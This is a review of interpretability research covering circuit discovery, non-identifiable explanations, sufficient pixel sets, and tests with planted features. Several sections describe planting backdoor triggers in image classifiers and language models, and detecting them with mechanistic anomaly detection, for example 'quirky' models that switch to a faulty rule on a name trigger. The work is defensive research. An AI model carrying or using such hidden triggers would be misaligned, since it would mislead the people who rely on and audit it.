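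All three circuits keep the same number of edges, 5% of the total, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It still does arithmetic equally well, which suggests that 5% of the edges is enough for both mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and added two tasks, identifying the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another and continuing a repeated sequence. With their main attribution method, the mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and tasks. With a cruder method, the pattern held in seven of nine combinations. In one exception, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding in the same Llama model scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that blending can happen without lowering the faithfulness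 score.

A mechanism can enter the circuit even if it accounts for fewer than half the prompts. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when recipient prompts made up 30% of one mixture, the resulting circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit found from recipient prompts alone. At 40%, the two circuits were equally faithful. But Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use. If one horse photograph in a hundred has a watermark, missing the mechanism that detects it seems a greater risk than blending that mechanism with others.

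### Several mechanisms within a task

Researchers rarely mix arithmetic with entity binding by accident, so Rai and colleagues also tested whether a single task can involve several mechanisms. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the complexity, the wording or the kind of names. In eight variants of entity binding, for example, every prompt lists eight objects, and only the position of the object the question is about differs between variants.

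They then compared pairs of variants that differ in one respect. A circuit found on one variant transfers to a second if it is about as faithful there as the second variant's own circuit. To allow for chance, they repeatedly resampled each variant's 200 test prompts, measured how much the scores varied, and counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than that variation.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
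|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the recipient | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. The totals are less informative about tasks in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding and each variant appears in several pairs. But some transfer failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

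One-way transfer between tasks has several possible explanations, which faithfulness scores can't distinguish. Suppose a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two, but a circuit for adding two doesn't work for three. The model may add the first two numbers as usual and then add the third in an extra step, in which case one mechanism contains the other. Or it may have separate mechanisms that share enough parts for the three-number circuit to handle two numbers. The three-number circuit could also be a blend of several mechanisms, like the circuits from mixed tasks.

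Comparing edges doesn't answer the question either. Rai and colleagues divided the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median ratio was 0.45 for pairs with no transfer, 0.55 for one-way transfer and 0.54 for transfer both ways, so one-way pairs overlap about as much as pairs that transfer both ways.

### Sorting the examples before finding circuits

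Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples first and then finding a circuit for each group, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version resembles the clustering of relevances in PCX, but it uses edges instead of channels:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much the answer depends on each edge.
2. Mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
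3. Use PCA to reduce this list, which has up to about a million entries, to 20 numbers.
4. Group the prompts with k-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way, and test it on prompts from all groups.

Finally, the researchers run the model with only one group's circuit intact to check whether groups with different attributions also depend on different parts of the model. They repeat this with random groups as a control.

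The method separated different tasks perfectly. Given a mixture of recipient and sequence prompts for GPT-2, it produced four groups of only recipient prompts and three of only sequence prompts. The sequence circuits had high faithfulness on sequence prompts and close to zero on almost all recipient prompts, and the recipient circuits showed the reverse. However, one recipient group consisted mostly of prompts with letters instead of names, and its circuit didn't work best on such prompts.

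The results within tasks were weaker. For the seven pairs with no transfer, nearly all examples ended up in a group dominated by one variant. In four of the seven, the circuits also clearly divided the variants between them, and in a fifth they did so less clearly. Random groups divided the variants in two of the seven. For pairs that transferred one way or both ways, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

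Rai and colleagues also gave the method the correct number of variants in these tests, because its automatic estimate produced too many groups. They describe the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, which seems right for clear differences but may be too strong for subtle ones.

### Several circuits and several readings

Even if all the inputs in a group share one mechanism, a faithful circuit may not identify it, because another circuit may be equally faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and study it in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

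Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in a network that had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in a part that contributes nothing, but preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

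A smaller network shows how a circuit can be interpreted in two ways. It has three hidden units, ReLU(2a − b), ReLU(2b − a) and ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is half the sum of the first two, minus the third.

| Inputs a, b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If units 1 and 2 count as "on" whenever they are above 0, they copy a and b, and the network computes "a or b, but not both". If they count as "on" only above 1.5, unit 1 detects "a without b", unit 2 detects "b without a", and the output is 1 when either is on. Both readings are correct for all four inputs. Ablation can decide between them in this case, because turning unit 3 off raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 1. This fits the first reading, in which unit 3 provides the "not both", while unit 3 has no role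 in the second.

Interventions don't always identify a single mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also started from two formulas for XOR and looked for units in the network that could implement them. They set a variable in the formula to the value it would have for another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the outputs agreed. Both formulas passed perfectly, with 159 different assignments of variables to units.

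When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. The number fell when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, perhaps because such a network has fewer spare units.

Méloux and colleagues also trained an image classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Testing every circuit in the whole network was impossible, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each one, joined to the intact earlier layers, gives a circuit for the full network. The task is still very easy, and they acknowledge that large models may behave differently.

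These counts combine distinct mechanisms with distinct descriptions of the same mechanism. A network with two separate sets of units that can each compute XOR has two mechanisms. If one set of units fits two formulas, either both describe the same mechanism, or only one is correct and a further experiment could rule out the other. Hu and colleagues add that an explanation may be stable at one level and unstable at another. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders find different features, but these may occupy much the same subspaces, so explanations that disagree about features could still agree about subspaces.

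Non-identifiability also weakens the evidence from transfer tests. When two circuits fail on each other's variants, the circuits differ, but the variants may still share a mechanism, because each variant may have other faithful circuits that the search didn't find.

### Several sufficient causes in one photograph

Sorting inputs can't help when a single photograph contains two features that are each enough for the label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define sufficiency and necessity for pixels:

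- A set of pixels is sufficient if the classifier gives the original label when it sees only those pixels and the rest are black or some other fixed value.
- A set is necessary if masking those pixels alone changes the label.
- A set is complete if it is both.

In each case, they require the smallest such set, in the sense that no pixel can be left out.

Under these definitions, if a set of pixels is sufficient but masking it doesn't change the label, the remaining pixels must also be sufficient. The evidence for the label is then redundant, because two sets that share no pixels are each sufficient. In a photograph of a horse with a watermark, for example, the horse and the watermark may each be enough for the label "horse".

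Averaged over three classifiers and three collections of photographs, Kelly and Chockler's program needed about 4% of the pixels for a sufficient set, which recovers the label, and about 53% for a complete set, which also reproduces the original confidence. The difference doesn't measure redundancy, because many of the extra pixels only adjust the confidence. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set put the correct label ahead of the other classes with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image.

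Showing a classifier more of an image can turn a correct label into a wrong one. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a ladybird "ladybug" from a small set of its pixels. When the researchers revealed a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. It changed back to "ladybug" when they showed the whole photograph.

This complicates the search for alternative routes. Masking pixels can change a real classifier's label because the remaining pixels now favour another class, even if the masked pixels don't overlap a set that is sufficient by itself. If revealing pixels could never remove a label, every necessary set would overlap every sufficient set, and masking a necessary set would break every route. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of sufficiency, in which the label must survive whatever other parts of the photograph are visible. Sets that meet this condition overlap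 every necessary set.

Finding exact sufficient sets of pixels is computationally intractable, so the program ranks pixels by estimated influence and adds them to the set in that order. This takes about six seconds per photograph for ResNet-50. Because the program follows a single ranking, it returns only one sufficient set.

Two sets of pixels can each be sufficient for a label through the same mechanism. In a photograph of two horses, either horse may be enough for the label, with the same units recognising both. Conversely, a single patch may activate separate mechanisms for shape and colour. Telling these cases apart requires ablating parts of the network as well as parts of the image.

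Ablation results can be hard to interpret because the rest of the network may compensate for the missing part. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for an ablated attention head, by amounts that varied between inputs. They also describe a neuroscience experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced parts of the motor cortex in one hemisphere, activity there recovered quickly. When they silenced both hemispheres, it didn't recover before the movement was due. The comparison revealed partly redundant modules that can restore each other, which silencing one hemisphere alone couldn't have established.

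### Familiar labels reached by unfamiliar routes

Sometimes it is enough to know that a network reached its label in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags such cases without first describing the mechanism. PCX looks for outliers by comparing relevances in a single layer, whereas *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that mechanistic anomaly detection needs a good account of what counts as one mechanism. Methods such as sparse autoencoders identify active features, but the weights implement the mechanisms.

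*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the weights without dividing them into mechanisms. The method starts with trusted images that the network classifies in the normal way. It makes many small random changes to the weights, staying close to the trained values, and records the loss on each image. For a new image, it computes the loss using the label the network predicts, so it doesn't need the correct label.

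If the predictions for two images depend on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together as those weights change. In the horse classifier, changing the watermark unit's weight would affect the loss for a watermark-only photograph but not for a shape-only one. The program correlates the losses of the new image with those of each trusted image. In one version, it averages these correlations within each class and uses the highest average as the score. A low score suggests that no trusted image shares the new image's mechanism.

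The researchers tested this on networks with backdoors. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some training images and gives them all the same label, and the network learns to assign that label whenever it sees the trigger. An aeroplane and a cat with a checkerboard may then both get the label "airplane", by different routes. The tests covered seven kinds of attack and four collections of images, with triggers in 5% of the training data. To rate a defence, Keenan and colleagues used

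DER = (reduction in successful attacks − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2,

where negative changes count as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces successful attacks from 100% to 10% and costs 4 percentage points of accuracy scores 0.93.

The best version of the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When the program could compare all the new images with one another, the average rose to 0.97, probably because images with the same trigger are similar. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.70, and the best earlier defence scored 0.59. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cutoff that gave each detection method its highest score. In practice, users would have to set the cutoff without knowing which images are anomalous.

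A natural shortcut may be harder to detect than a planted trigger. Keenan and colleagues explain their results by noting that a hidden backdoor must not disturb ordinary predictions, so it relies mainly on weights that have little effect on ordinary images. A watermark on a fifth of the horse photographs, by contrast, would contribute to ordinary predictions. If the trusted set contained such photographs, the program would also treat reliance on the watermark as normal. Keenan and colleagues stress that the trusted set must contain images for which one trusts the mechanism as well as the label.

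In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested language models that can reach the same answer in two ways. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, which includes "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it contains a name from another, which includes "Bob". The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and in those cases it is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the model used it.

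One detector measured how far a prompt's activations were from those of trusted Alice prompts, taking into account how much activations normally vary. When the two routes gave the same answer, its average AUC was 0.83 in Mistral 7B and 0.75 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave different answers, it was 0.79 and 0.71. Detection therefore didn't depend on a strange answer. However, a detector may respond to the name in the prompt instead of the faulty rule. The researchers tried to prevent this by using several names and testing on ones that the detector hadn't seen in training, which made detection harder on most tasks.

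The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Detectors often worked almost perfectly on arithmetic, but their average AUC for Llama on questions about city populations was 0.49, no better than guessing. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task. Keenan and colleagues report better results on language models, with AUCs of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor. However, those models had learned to give a conspicuous fixed reply, such as an insult, when the trigger appeared.

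### Image classes and the case for a blended summary

The experiments by Rai and colleagues apply to image classes only by analogy. The mechanisms for recognising horse photographs all contribute to the same logit, whereas arithmetic and entity binding lead to different words. Separate mechanisms within a class could therefore be harder to distinguish, or they could overlap more. The 136 pairs also provide no estimate of how many image classes have several mechanisms.

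The two-route horse classifier is a counterexample to the original argument even if blending is rare in trained classifiers. How common blending is remains an empirical question. One could check a particular class for blending by finding separate circuits for photographs with and without a suspected shortcut, testing each circuit on the other group, and then finding a circuit for the mixture.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. By this standard, a blended summary can be a good explanation. For example, the mixed circuit in Llama predicts the model's behaviour on arithmetic and entity binding, even if the person using it doesn't know that the circuit contains two mechanisms.

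The mixed circuit is less useful for control. Disabling arithmetic without affecting entity binding requires knowing which edges serve which task, and the mixed circuit doesn't show this. Removing the whole circuit would probably damage both.

A summary can also stop predicting well when the mixture of inputs changes. Suppose one summary has a faithfulness of 0.9 on every horse photograph, while another has a faithfulness of 1 on the 90% without a watermark and 0 on the 10% with one. Both average 0.9. In a new collection where half the photographs have a watermark, the first would still average 0.9, but the second would average 0.5.

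## Tests with planted features and human readers

One can check any explanation of the toy horse classifier against its formula, but a trained network has no such reference. If an explanation of "horse" doesn't mention a watermark, either the network ignores watermarks or the explanation is incomplete. Researchers therefore plant a feature by training a network to assign a certain class whenever the feature is present. They confirm that the network does so, then check whether an explanation reveals the feature. Kroeger and Bindschaedler did this with their coloured patches, but they knew what to look for, which makes a planted feature easier to recognise in an explanation.

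### Planting a second route to a class

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. There were four triggers of each kind:

| Kind of trigger | Examples | How often the trigger produced the planted label |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into a photograph | smiley → "bullfrog", clownfish → "albatross" | 92–98% |
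| Style applied to a whole photograph | elephant skin → "ice cream", wood grain → "capuchin" | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the scene | fork → "cicada", apple → "bucket" | 31–43% |

The researchers planted the fork by relabelling photographs that already contained one as "cicada". They relabelled roughly 870 of the 1.3 million training photographs, or about one in 1,500. The collection has about 1,300 photographs of real cicadas, so forks were more common among the photographs labelled "cicada" than the source tag was among the horse photographs that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied. Planting all the trojans lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

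Each trojan gives the network a second way to predict a class. The network predicts "bullfrog" when it sees a frog, but also when a smiley is added to any photograph. Half of the patch and style triggers each work on only one source class. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an "orangutan", but the researchers trained it to ignore the star on other objects. Their survey asked only about the trigger, so a participant could answer correctly without learning that the wallet matters.

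### Looking for the triggers

Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that produce images without examples of the trigger. Four applied versions of feature visualisation to either the class logit or hidden units. Most of the others searched for patches that change a photograph's label when pasted into it. For example, "robust feature-level adversaries" use an image generator to make patches that look more like real objects, and SNAFUE searches 265,457 natural images for ones that activate the network in a similar way to such patches.

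For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a page for the competition that followed, gives the best result as 49%. The strongest methods were SNAFUE, both kinds of robust adversaries, and a version of feature visualisation for the class logit that generates the pixels with a small network. Showing the images from all nine methods together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

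The test suits patch methods particularly well because they search for something that changes the label when added to another photograph, which is also how patch triggers work. A class prototype fills the whole image and can reach a high logit without containing the trigger.

SNAFUE can miss the right image even when its collection contains it. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to the collection, only two appeared among SNAFUE's ten best images.

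Attribution methods had an easier task, because the photographs they were tested on already contained a patch trigger. The test compared the heatmaps from 16 methods with the trigger's true position, using a simple edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, beat the edge detector consistently in both networks. Five other methods, not including LRP, beat it on average by modest margins. This is a concern for SpRAy, which needs heatmaps that highlight the shortcut. However, a heatmap can highlight a trigger and still score poorly if it also highlights other things.

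### Class pictures against unit pictures

The benchmark also compared class-level and unit-level pictures of the same network. For the unit-level pictures, Casper and colleagues ran validation photographs through the network and doubled the activation of each unit in the last hidden layer, one at a time. They then synthesised a picture for each of the ten units whose doubling raised the target class's logit most on average.

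These pictures helped people less than pictures synthesised for the class logit itself. The researchers suggest two reasons. The network may recognise a trigger by a pattern across several units, and many of the selected units may represent features unrelated to the trigger.

The method of selecting units may also have put the unit-level pictures at a disadvantage. Ordinary validation photographs don't contain the planted smiley patch, so a unit that responds only to that patch would have an activation of zero on all of them. Doubling that activation would have no effect, so the unit could not make the top ten.

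A unit for a natural trigger, such as a fork, could also rank too low because few validation photographs contain the trigger. Even if the unit had a large effect on those photographs, its average effect would be small. Ranking units by their largest effect on any photograph, as SemanticLens does with relevance, would make such a unit easier to find. The result is therefore evidence against ranking units by average effect, but it doesn't show that class-level explanations are better in general.

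### The SaTML 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a contest to improve on the 49%. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known triggers, and 100 people evaluated each of the four featured entries using the same eight-option questions. Entrants could also guess four secret natural-object triggers by any means. MIT CSAIL gives these results:

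| Entry | What it produces | Rank in the human survey | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained image generator | 1 (new record) | 4 of 4 |
| FEUD | Patches with captions, redrawn by a second image generator | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Lists of words | 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Synthesised images of the class | 4 | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Natural images used as patches | not ranked | 1 of 4 |

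The three highest-ranked entries all discounted the class's ordinary features in some way. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD both penalised patches that resembled the target class, and RFLA-Gen2 also looked for differences between the trojaned network's predictions and those of a clean one.

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) adapts TCAV so that a concept can be specified by name alone. It learns a linear map from CLIP's representations to the network's activations, which turns a word into a concept direction. The entry ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than an ordinary pretrained network was. The paper also applies the method to chest X-rays, where labelled examples of concepts are expensive.

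These techniques may work less well for natural shortcuts. If a network learned from its original training data to rely on watermarks, a second network trained on the same data would probably rely on them too. Subtracting one network's sensitivities from the other's could then remove the watermark from the list. Penalising resemblance to the class could have the same effect if the reference images have watermarks.

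### Why a class prototype can miss the trigger

Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation entry had no clean network for comparison. They found that maximising the logit tended to hide subtle features, including trojans, behind the class's stronger natural features. A trigger only has to raise the frog logit enough to change the label, but a picture full of frogs may raise it much further.

They tried to address this by replacing the logit objective with one based on cosine similarity and adding a diversity objective, but the results still showed the same tendency.

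An example shows why diversity may not be enough. Suppose a batch already contains a bullfrog, and the program chooses a second picture by its logit minus λ times its similarity to the first:

| Second picture | Logit | Similarity to the first | Score, λ = 20 | Score, λ = 40 | Score, λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another bullfrog | 29 | 0.6 | **17** | 5 | −7 |
| Smiley | 15 | 0.1 | 13 | **11** | 9 |
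| Meaningless texture | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

The smiley appears in the batch only if λ is between 28 and 50, and someone who doesn't know about the smiley can't tell which setting is right. If the class has many natural facets, each also competes with the trigger for a place in the batch.

Some of the wrong guesses in the competition also resembled the target class or something that often appears with it. The SNAFUE entrant guessed "boxing gloves" for the class "punching bag", where the trigger was a potted plant, and "barrel" for "drum", where the trigger was a carrot. Both guesses may describe features that the network does use to predict these classes, so an explanation can fail this test and still be accurate about a feature other than the planted one.

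### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Participants in the benchmark knew there was something to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of ten dog breeds. In each network with a shortcut, one class had a planted signal: a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

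To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. This shows that the signal is often sufficient for the label, but not whether it is necessary, because the network may also recognise the class in the intended way.

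TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts explicitly. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that radiologists use to judge bone age, the scores didn't differ significantly between shortcut and normal networks, so a reader would have had no clear warning of the shortcut. TCAV failed to detect the blurred background even when the researchers tested for it.

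Automatic extraction wasn't a reliable substitute, because the segmentation step in ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. ACE can present a shortcut as a separate concept only if segmentation isolates it.

Attribution methods highlighted the visible tag even in networks that didn't use it. The researchers compared heatmaps with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For the dog classifier, the simplest method, which uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, scored 0.71 on the shortcut network and 0.76 on the normal one, so a reader could easily have concluded that the normal network was the one using the tag.

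Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible shortcuts and the other didn't. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
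|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (heatmap) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut network. People who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores still rated it one point below the normal network, so those explanations may have conveyed some information. People who saw influential training images were equally cautious about both networks. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut network.

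In the group that received a warning but no explanation, the shortcut network even had the higher median, so one-point differences on this scale should be interpreted with caution. Still, the results suggest that these explanations are better for confirming a suspected shortcut than for revealing an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which builds on this research, argues though that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

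### Predicting what activates a unit

A person can also use an explanation to predict what happens when part of an image disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this for individual units of InceptionV1:

1. Participants saw nine reference images for a unit. Depending on their group, these were synthesised images, the photographs that activate the unit most, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.
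2. They then saw two copies of a new photograph that strongly activates the unit, each with a square of uniform colour covering a different part.
3. They chose the copy that they thought would activate the unit more.

For each photograph, the researchers placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least, to make the difference as clear as possible. They recruited 323 people online and used data from 50 in each of the five groups. Each participant answered 18 main questions.

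Participants were right 67% or 68% of the time with synthesised images (the paper gives both figures), 66–67% with the other kinds of reference image, and 60% with none. Random guessing would give 50%, but people could often do better by assuming that the unit responds to the main object in the photograph. The synthesised images therefore raised accuracy by only seven or eight percentage points compared with no reference images, and they had no significant advantage over real photographs. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did about equally well with every kind of reference image.

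In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants chose which of two photographs would activate a unit more. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that real photographs helped them more than synthesised images did. Together, the studies are evidence against the claim that synthesised images isolate the cause of a unit's activation in a way people can use. They don't show that units are impossible to understand, since nine images with no label or measurement are a very limited explanation.

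The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods with 1,150 participants across three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios. The researchers conclude that improving attribution methods is not enough and that people also need explanations with different kinds of information.

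### Easier questions than an auditor faces

A multiple-choice question gives participants the possible answers. Someone who sees an orange smear may choose "clownfish" because it is the most orange option, but might never have thought of a clownfish without the list. Casper and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the correct answers for TABOR, a method whose images looked like noise.

The captions from the FEUD entry give an idea of how well triggers can be identified without a list of options. Moore and Shriver published one for each of the 12 known triggers. Six clearly describe the trigger, such as a yellow object with a face for the smiley and three doughnuts in a bag for the doughnut. The strawberry caption mentions only a piece of fruit. The other five, for the apple and all four styles, miss the trigger. The jaguar style caption describes a dog in the grass, which fits the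 target class, the vizsla breed, better than the trigger. FEUD penalizes resemblance to the target class, but the penalty evidently did not remove all of that class's ordinary features.

A related problem in VITAL's user studies and the tests of part-prototypes is that people could often answer by recognising an object or counting class numbers.

Planted triggers are also more clear-cut than most natural shortcuts. Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn trojans as strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than real bugs. A natural shortcut may have no clear boundary, or it may add a little evidence to many predictions without being enough to determine any of them. The four secret triggers were weaker, producing the planted label on only 18–40% of photographs, but two entries correctly identified all of them. However, the entrants knew how many triggers there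 were and that each was a natural object, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

Most of these results come from older convolutional networks, such as InceptionV1, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and may not carry over to newer designs. The experiments didn't test PCX, DRSA or features from sparse autoencoders, all of which could separate a trigger from a class's natural features. To compare class-level and unit-level explanations more fairly, researchers could give both to people examining the same network. They would choose the units by their largest effects as well as their average ones, and ask people to describe anything suspicious instead of picking from eight answers.
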